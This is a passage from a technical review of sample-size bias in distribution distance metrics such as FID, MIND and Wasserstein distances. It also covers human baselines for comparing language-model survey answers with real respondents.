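RTD, the new estimator, reaches the lower bound. Its approach also works for a simpler problem, estimating the square of an unknown mean. Squaring a sample's mean gives an overestimate on average, but multiplying the means of two independent halves of the sample gives an unbiased estimate. RTD first estimates the covariance roughly from a pilot sample and writes the distance as a series in that estimate's error. When a term multiplies k copies of the error, RTD estimates each copy from a separate batch. It drops the terms beyond a certain order because they are negligible.

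In the simulation with 5,000 features, RTD averaged 4.90 against the true 5. Nobody knows the true FID for real images, so Chen and colleagues compared each estimate with an RTD estimate from 300,000 images. VALE₂ in the table is their improved extrapolation, which also cancels the 1/n² term and gives noisier scores less weight.

| Generated images | Usual FID | FID∞ | VALE₂ | RTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
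| 10,000 | 3.588 | 0.211 | 0.137 | 101.6 |
| 20,000 | 1.724 | 0.159 | 0.107 | 0.490 |
| 50,000 | 0.629 | 0.135 | 0.105 | 0.079 |

With 50,000 images, RTD has one eighth the error of the usual estimate. Measuring this against an RTD reference could favor RTD, but it also had the lowest error on Inception features when the reference was FID∞ or the usual estimate from 300,000 images. RTD fails badly with 10,000 images, and its guarantee requires batches that are large compared with the number of features. VALE₂ is safer at that size, where it is about as accurate as FID∞ with 50,000 images.

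### The Monge Inception Distance

Berthet, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MIND*, keep the Inception features but replace the fitted normals with slices. Their Monge Inception Distance (MIND) is

MIND = 3d × the average over directions of the squared W2 distance between the projected features.

For two samples of equal size, this means sorting each sample's projections and averaging the squared gaps between values of equal rank. Between 100 and 1,000 directions suffice, while 10 give clearly worse results. The factor 3d, about 6,000 for Inception features, brings the values close to FID. The d compensates for projection, since a shift of length v has an average squared projection of v²/d. Berthet and colleagues chose the 3 to fit the scores of a model during training.

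Like FID, MIND is a plug-in estimate and is too high, but by much less. For independent standard normal features and 5,000 points in each sample, a perfect generator has an average FID of about 420 and an average MIND of about 8. MIND's slices need no covariance matrix, so its bias grows like d/n, while FID's grows like d²/n. At this sample size, a generator whose spread is up to 20 per cent too small gets a better average FID than a perfect one, but the same is true of MIND only up to about 0.14 per cent.

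Berthet and colleagues report that MIND computed on 5,000 images can replace FID computed on 50,000. As they trained a diffusion model on small ImageNet images, the two scores were highly correlated, and MIND tracked the number of training steps more closely than FID did. They also ran tests where the correct answer was known.

- **Real against generated images.** MIND reliably put generated images farther from real ones than a second real sample from 5,000 images on. FID needed more than 10,000.
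- **Order of five training checkpoints.** MIND did about as well as MMD and as a sliced FID, which compares only the mean and standard deviation along each line.
- **Increasing damage.** They blurred images, pasted faint squares on them or mixed in 1 to 10 per cent of celebrity faces. From 5,000 images on, MIND ordered the levels as well as MMD did, and FID did worse on every task.

The results support slicing over the usual FID, but several other scores also avoid the large covariance error. These tests used the plug-in estimate of FID, so the tenfold saving does not apply to a comparison with VALE₂ or RTD. MIND is also over a hundred times faster to compute at its recommended size, but Chen and colleagues found that even their slowest FID estimator took at most two seconds, which is negligible compared with the time needed to generate the images.

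### What each score can miss

With unlimited data, FID is zero for any two feature distributions with the same mean and covariance. *What FID Hides* (Chen, 2026) adjusted 512 images of random noise until their features matched the mean and covariance of real ones. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, against 58.6 for 512 real photographs. The real photographs scored high because the sample was small, but more data would not help FID distinguish distributions with the same mean and covariance. In another test, Chen built a two-cluster distribution with the mean and covariance of real features. Its FID was 24.5 with 2,000 points and 2.00 with 25,000, almost the same as the 24.3 and 1.99 for real data against real data. Better estimators of FID have the same limitation because they estimate the same quantity.

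MIND is zero only if the feature distributions are equal, but it can give large differences very little weight. Suppose half of 2,048 independent normal features have standard deviation 2 and the other half have standard deviation 1, and a generator swaps the two halves. FID is then 2,048, but MIND is only about 5 because almost every random line mixes both halves about equally. With 5,000 points per sample, chance differences between the sample means alone would add about 6 to a perfect generator's score.

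Berthet and colleagues tested deliberate manipulation by imperceptibly altering 4,096 copies of one image so that their features approached a set of points with the mean and covariance of the real data. FID fell to 11 per cent of its original value and MMD to 12 per cent. MIND fell least, to 31 per cent. In many dimensions, quite different sets of points can have similar projections onto most lines.

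| Score | What it can miss with unlimited data | Typical error with few samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sliced W1 | Nothing entirely, but differences in few directions count little | Too high, by up to order 1/√n, plus error from the choice of directions |
| Usual FID | Everything except mean and covariance | Too high, by up to order d²/n, depending on the model |
| FID∞, VALE₂ and RTD | The same as FID | Little bias with enough samples, but estimates can be far off or negative with too few |
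| MIND | Nothing entirely, but differences that most projections hide count little | Too high, by about order d/n for well-behaved features |

FID and MIND also depend on the network that produces the features. Bischoff and colleagues note that different images can have identical features, so two image distributions can differ even when their feature distributions match exactly.

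## How can an evaluator separate a model's error from sampling error?

On the real line, an evaluator can estimate how much of a W1 score is sampling error by measuring the W1 distance between two samples of real data. The methods below are ordered roughly from least to most demanding. Researchers who compare language models' answers with survey answers now use several of these methods.

### Matching sample sizes and measuring a baseline

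The simplest precaution is to score every model with the same number of generated points against the same real points. If there are 10,000 outputs from one model and only 1,000 from another, the evaluator can score the larger set in ten batches of 1,000 and average the results. The bias in the scores can still differ between models because it depends on each model's spread and error, but unequal sample sizes no longer add to the difference.

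An evaluator can estimate what a perfect model would score by comparing real data with real data. If the model is scored on n real points and m generated ones, the evaluator computes the baseline from n + m real points, divided at random into groups of n and m. It is better to average over many random divisions, because a single one gives a noisy estimate. For uniform data, the distance between two samples has a standard deviation of 43 per cent of its mean. If some people contributed several values, all of a person's values should go into the same group.

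Often there are only n real points in total, so the evaluator can compare only two halves of n/2 points each. As Hung points out, these halves have the wrong sizes for the full comparison. Since the baseline distance is proportional to √(1/n + 1/m), multiplying the split-half distance by

½ × √(1 + n/m)

corrects for the sizes. The factor is 0.71 when m equals n and approaches 0.5 as m grows. In Hung's example of 500 citizens and 50 representatives, the factor is 1.66, which turns the split-half distance of 0.30 points into the correct baseline of 0.50. This rescaling relies on the standard rate, so it can fail for heavy-tailed data.

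### More generated data, and enough real data

If the evaluator generates ten times as many points as there are real ones, the baseline comes within 5 per cent of its lowest possible value for that real sample. When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, the evaluator can often read the probability the model gives to each option. Q is then known exactly, and only the real data have sampling error.

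Before collecting data, the evaluator can use the baseline formula to choose a sample size. Suppose a generator produces adult heights, the real heights are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 7 cm, and the smallest error that matters is 0.5 cm. For a standard normal distribution, the baseline with n points in each sample is 1.29 × √(2/n). For the heights, this becomes 9.0 × √(2/n) cm, which falls below 0.5 cm when n is above about 650. With unlimited generated heights, about 325 real ones are enough.

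Samples of 650 heights each are a bare minimum. At that size, a shift of 0.5 cm is only 1.29 times the standard error of the difference between the two sample means. Even the best test for a shift, which compares the means, would detect it only 25 per cent of the time at the usual 5 per cent false-alarm rate. Reducing the baseline to half the smallest difference of interest takes four times the data, or 2,600 heights in each sample, and raises the detection rate to 73 per cent.

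If the distribution of the data is unknown, the evaluator can estimate J1 from a pilot sample. The evaluator sorts the pilot values, multiplies each gap between neighbours by √(F_n(1 − F_n)) in that gap, and adds up the products. This estimate tends to be slightly too low because a small pilot sample misses part of the tails.

### Subtracting the baseline

A perfect model has an average score equal to the baseline, so subtracting the baseline makes its average zero. Papp and Sherlock study this correction. Let P′_m be a second real sample, independent of P_n and of the same size as the generated sample. The corrected score is

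L = W1(P_n, Q_m) − W1(P_n, P′_m).

On average, L never exceeds the true distance. The triangle inequality has already given an upper limit on the average raw score, which is W1(P, Q) plus the baseline distance. The mean of W1(P_n, P′_m) is that baseline, so subtracting it gives

mean of L ≤ W1(P, Q).

The correction can remove far too much. The table shows its effect in the earlier example of a standard normal P and a generator shifted by δ, with 1,000 points in each sample.

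| True distance δ | Average raw score | Average after subtracting the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.058 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.060 | 0.002 |
| 0.05 | 0.072 | 0.014 |
| 0.1 | 0.108 | 0.050 |
| 0.2 | 0.202 | 0.144 |

At a shift of 0.05, subtracting the baseline leaves a score of only 0.014. The raw score is too high by 0.022 and the corrected score is too low by 0.036, so the correction makes the estimate worse. It helps only for very small shifts, where the bias is close to the baseline.

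On average, the true distance lies between the corrected score and the raw score, here between 0.014 and 0.072. This range is not a confidence interval, and any one pair of samples can give a range that misses the true distance.

L can also be negative. If the model is perfect and both samples have the same size, L is positive as often as it is negative, because swapping the generated sample with the second real one reverses the sign of L. A positive value is therefore weak evidence of an error, and a permutation test is a better check. Papp and Sherlock advise against taking the absolute value of negative results, since that would hide the noise.

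### Subtracting half of each baseline

Subtracting the same number from every model's score leaves the ranking unchanged, so a model with too little spread that beats the correct one on the raw score still beats it after the correction. For example, if an outcome has probability 0.05 and there are ten real and ten generated observations, a model that never produces the outcome scores 0.050 on average, while the correct model scores 0.066. Subtracting 0.066 from both changes the averages to −0.016 and 0.

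For samples of equal size, subtracting half of the real baseline and half of the model's own baseline solves this problem:

W1(P_n, Q_n) − ½ × W1(P_n, P′_n) − ½ × W1(Q_n, Q′_n).

At each threshold, the mean of this expression is the Cramér distance between the distributions of F_n(x) and G_n(x). It is never negative, and it is zero at every threshold only if F and G are equal, so the correct model has the lowest average, zero. In the example, the model that omits the outcome now has an average of 0.017, because its baseline is zero. The average never exceeds W1(P, Q), since the same upper limit holds with P and Q exchanged. When two models are both wrong, the worse one can still have the lower average.

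### A stronger result for squared W2

Papp and Sherlock obtain more for the squared W2 distance. Their corrected score is

U = W2(P_n, Q_n)² − W2(P_n, P′_n)².

If Q differs from P only by a shift, U equals the true squared distance on average, whatever the sample size. On the line, a shift of δ does not change which points the sorted pairing matches. Squaring the shifted gaps adds δ² to their average, plus a cross term with mean zero. For a shift of 0.05, U therefore has a mean of 0.0025. Absolute values do not expand in this way, which is why the W1 version falls short.

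If Q is more spread out than P, U is on average at least as high as the true value. "More spread out" here means that the optimal transport plan from Q to P never moves two points farther apart. On the line, this means that any two quantiles of Q are at least as far apart as the corresponding quantiles of P. For normal distributions in any dimension, it means that Q has at least as much variance as P in every direction.

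A short calculation proves the result on the line. Create both samples from the same random levels u, with x = F⁻¹(u) and y = G⁻¹(u). For each rank i, the mean squared gap between x₍ᵢ₎ and y₍ᵢ₎ equals the squared difference of their means, plus both variances, minus twice their covariance. Averaged over the ranks, this is W2(P, Q)². Independent samples have no covariance term, and the baseline is twice the variance of x₍ᵢ₎. Hence

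mean of U − W2(P, Q)² = 2 × the average over ranks of the covariance of x₍ᵢ₎ and y₍ᵢ₎ − x₍ᵢ₎.

If Q is more spread out, y − x and x both increase with u, so their covariance is at least zero and U is not too low on average. If P is more spread out, the covariance is at most zero and U is not too high on average.

With 1,000 points in each sample and a standard normal P, the average U is close to the true squared distance. If the model's standard deviation is 1.1, the true squared distance is 0.0100, the raw score averages about 0.017 and U averages about 0.0106. If the standard deviation is 0.9, the true squared distance is still 0.0100, the raw score averages about 0.016 and U averages about 0.0094. An evaluator who suspects that the model has too little spread and wants an upper bound can subtract the model's own baseline instead.

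The condition is sufficient for U to be an upper bound, but not always necessary. Papp and Sherlock compared a distribution whose coordinates alternated between variance 1 and variance 4 with one that had the same variance in every coordinate. The condition requires this shared variance to be at least 4, but in simulations U remained an upper bound down to about 2.5, where the two distributions have the same total variance.

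Papp (2025), in *Methodology and theory for unbiased Markov chain Monte Carlo and alternatives*, presents the later version of the method as *Centered plug-in estimation of Wasserstein distances*. He now says that U is often an approximate upper bound and that L, in its W2 form, is always an approximate lower bound. The method is meant to check approximate methods of statistical inference, where an estimate has to fall as the approximation improves.

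### Comparing language models with survey respondents

One-dimensional W1 is now common in research that uses language models to answer surveys in place of people. Most survey answers lie on an ordered scale, such as "very likely" to "very unlikely", which researchers number from 1 to K. W1 is then the sum of the absolute differences between the two distribution functions at the K − 1 steps of the scale. Dividing by K − 1 puts the distance between 0 and 1. Researchers prefer W1 to the KL divergence because it takes the order of the options into account.

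For a four-option question with evenly spread answers, the baseline formula gives the following average distances on the 0-to-1 scale.

| Respondents | Perfect model, probabilities known | Perfect model, 100 sampled answers | Second survey of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.051 | 0.063 | 0.073 |
| 100 | 0.036 | 0.051 | 0.051 |
| 500 | 0.016 | 0.040 | 0.023 |
| 1,000 | 0.011 | 0.038 | 0.016 |

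The values for independent respondents are at most about 10 per cent higher for any distribution of answers, because J1 cannot exceed half the length of the scale. Many surveys also weight respondents to match the population, which usually increases the sampling error.

Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, obtained a human baseline by randomly splitting data from 85 people in half 2,000 times. These people had completed two psychological scales, one measuring belief in a just world and the other comparing gut feelings towards two racial groups. Cummins simulated the same people with 252 combinations of model, settings, prompt format and demographic detail.

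| Scale | Two human halves, mean | Two human halves, 95% interval | Models, mean | Models, central 95% of combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in a just world | 0.05 | 0.02 to 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.04 to 0.36 |
| Gut feelings | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.12 |

Each human half has only 42 or 43 people, whereas the model scores compare 85 people with up to 85 simulated ones. Multiplying the split-half distances by 0.71 to adjust for the larger samples gives baselines of about 0.035 and 0.021. The average model error is more than five times the baseline on the first scale and more than three times on the second, which is a clearer difference than the table suggests. Even this baseline may be slightly high for prompts that include demographic details. Those details describe the same 85 people, so a perfect simulation could resemble them more closely than 85 new respondents would.

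The best combinations are harder to judge. Their scores are close to the baseline, but they are the lowest of about 250 scores computed against the same small group of people, so some may be low by luck. Scoring the chosen combination on new respondents would show how much of its advantage was luck.

Cummins found a similar problem with the correlation between the two scales. The median difference in correlation was 0.24 between two human halves and 0.26 between a simulated sample and a human half. On average, only 45 per cent of the combinations beat the human benchmark in a given split, but at least one did so in 99.7 per cent of splits. With so many combinations, a single one beating the benchmark once is weak evidence that it simulates people well.

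### Baselines for groups of different sizes

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained language models to predict how groups of Americans answer opinion questions. They read the model's probability for each answer directly, so the model adds no sampling error. For the human baseline, they repeatedly drew respondents from the original sample and measured the distance between each draw and that sample. If each draw is as large as the original sample, this estimates the distance between a sample and the population it came from, which is the right baseline when the model's probabilities are known. Comparing two random halves of the sample would give a value about twice as high.

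Averaged over questions and groups, the human baseline was 0.031 on Pew Research Center questions and 0.033 on General Social Survey questions. The trained models scored 0.094 to 0.106 on the Pew questions and 0.096 to 0.121 on the General Social Survey questions, roughly three to four times the baseline.

Subtracting the baseline shows that the improvement on the Pew questions is real. The best trained model scored 0.094, so its true average distance should be between 0.063 and 0.094. The same model with the best prompt but no training scored 0.138, which gives a range of 0.107 to 0.138, entirely above the trained model's range.

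Small groups have higher baselines, which ranged from 0.013 for people aged 65 and over to 0.043 for people who had not finished high school. To compare groups fairly, Suh and colleagues divided each improvement by the difference between the untrained model's score and the group's baseline, so that a perfect model reaches 100 per cent in every group.

| Group | Baseline | Before training | After training | Fall in raw score | Share of the gap closed |
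|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 65 and over | 0.013 | 0.195 | 0.115 | 41% | 44% |
| Did not finish high school | 0.043 | 0.161 | 0.101 | 37% | 51% |

The correction reverses the order of these two groups. However, subtracting the full baseline removes too much when a model is far from the data, so the 51 per cent may not be a good measure of the true improvement, and the order of the groups remains uncertain.

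The baseline also limits forecasts of progress. Suh and colleagues extrapolate from results for smaller training sets that 25 times as much training data would bring one model's score to 0.07. Their trend line is straight on logarithmic axes, but it cannot stay straight indefinitely, because even a perfect model would average about 0.031 on those questions.

### Intervals for small groups

Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, compared three models' answers with those of respondents from China, Slovakia and the United States, who rated the importance of God in their lives from 1 to 10. They divided the respondents by country, sex, age and education into 63 groups of at least 10 people, and asked each model to answer 100 times as a member of each group.

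Some groups had about 10 respondents and others more than 300. Czolgowski and Iyasele resampled each group's answers 1,000 times and used the middle 95 per cent of the resulting distances as a confidence interval. The intervals' widths ranged from about 0.30 for the smallest groups to below 0.05 for the largest. This roughly matches the standard rate, at which 30 times as many respondents should make the interval about 5.5 times narrower.

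Czolgowski and Iyasele ranked groups by the lower end of the interval instead of the score to find the groups that each model represented worst. This makes a small group with a high score due to chance less likely to reach the top of the list. They acknowledge that the method can miss small groups that the model really represents badly.

The intervals leave out the sampling error in the model's answers. Czolgowski and Iyasele treat the 100 model answers as fixed, but they are partly random and would differ somewhat in another run. If the model's answers vary as much as the respondents', the 100 model answers contribute more sampling error than a group of 300 people, and including both sources would make the interval about twice as wide. The omission matters less when a model nearly always gives the same answer. One model, asked to answer as a middle-aged American man with a medium level of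 education, gave the answer 5 in 90 per cent of cases, while the most common human answer was 10.

The bootstrap is also unreliable where a model is nearly right. The model has large errors in the worst groups, so their intervals are more trustworthy in this respect.

### Studies without a human baseline

*ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models know how attitudes have changed. It uses 10,360 pairs of survey results, each pair from the same question asked in the same country in two different years. The W1 distance between the two sets of answers measures how much people's attitudes changed, and pairs with a distance of at most 0.03 count as stable. Each survey had at least 500 respondents per question, but the main text doesn't report what W1 distance to expect between two surveys when attitudes have not changed.

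For a four-option question with evenly spread answers, the baseline formula gives an average distance of 0.023 between two such surveys with 500 respondents each. About a quarter of these pairs would exceed 0.03 by chance, compared with about 7 per cent if each survey had 1,000 respondents. Some of the 5,535 pairs classed as moderate changes, between 0.03 and 0.10, may therefore reflect no real change.

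A main finding is that models predict too little change. Sampling error exaggerates this, because it inflates the measured human change but not the change between two distributions that a model states directly. This exaggeration should be greatest for small changes. But the models captured the smallest share of the change when it was 0.20 or more, where sampling error is almost irrelevant, so the finding does not depend on sampling error.

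Saha and colleagues' conclusion that the models' predictions often resemble earlier attitudes is less secure. When the prompt named no year, the predictions were closest to the newest survey in only 46 to 48 per cent of cases. But if attitudes had not changed, the newer of two equally large surveys would be closest half the time by chance, and the newest of three only a third of the time. A calculation limited to questions with large changes would be more informative.

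*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of getting a distribution of opinions from a model. In emulation, the model answers many times as a survey participant and the researchers count the answers. In estimation, the model states the percentages directly. The paper tests three models, each before and after the further training that turns it into an assistant, on 59 Pew questions with four options. The main text compares the scores with those of a uniform distribution but gives no human baseline. The error bars come from resampling the questions, so they show how the results might change with other questions, not with other respondents.

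In emulation, the versions without further training were closer to the human answers in all three cases. Their W1 errors, not rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, were 0.42 to 0.46, compared with 0.57 to 0.70 for the assistants. Sampling error is unlikely to explain this gap, because the assistants' responses varied much less, and the upward bias is usually smaller when answers vary less. Correcting for the bias would therefore probably widen the gap.

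Emulation and estimation errors are harder to compare, because the emulation error includes noise from the finite number of answers, which a stated distribution doesn't have. One model without further training had an error of 0.443 in emulation and 0.460 in estimation. If each emulated distribution came from 100 varied answers, this noise would give even a perfect emulator an average error of about 0.11, several times the difference between the two scores.

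Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest estimation error, 0.267. Without a human baseline, readers cannot tell exactly how much of this is the model's error. With 500 respondents and evenly spread answers, a perfect estimator would still score about 0.05 on average from sampling error alone.
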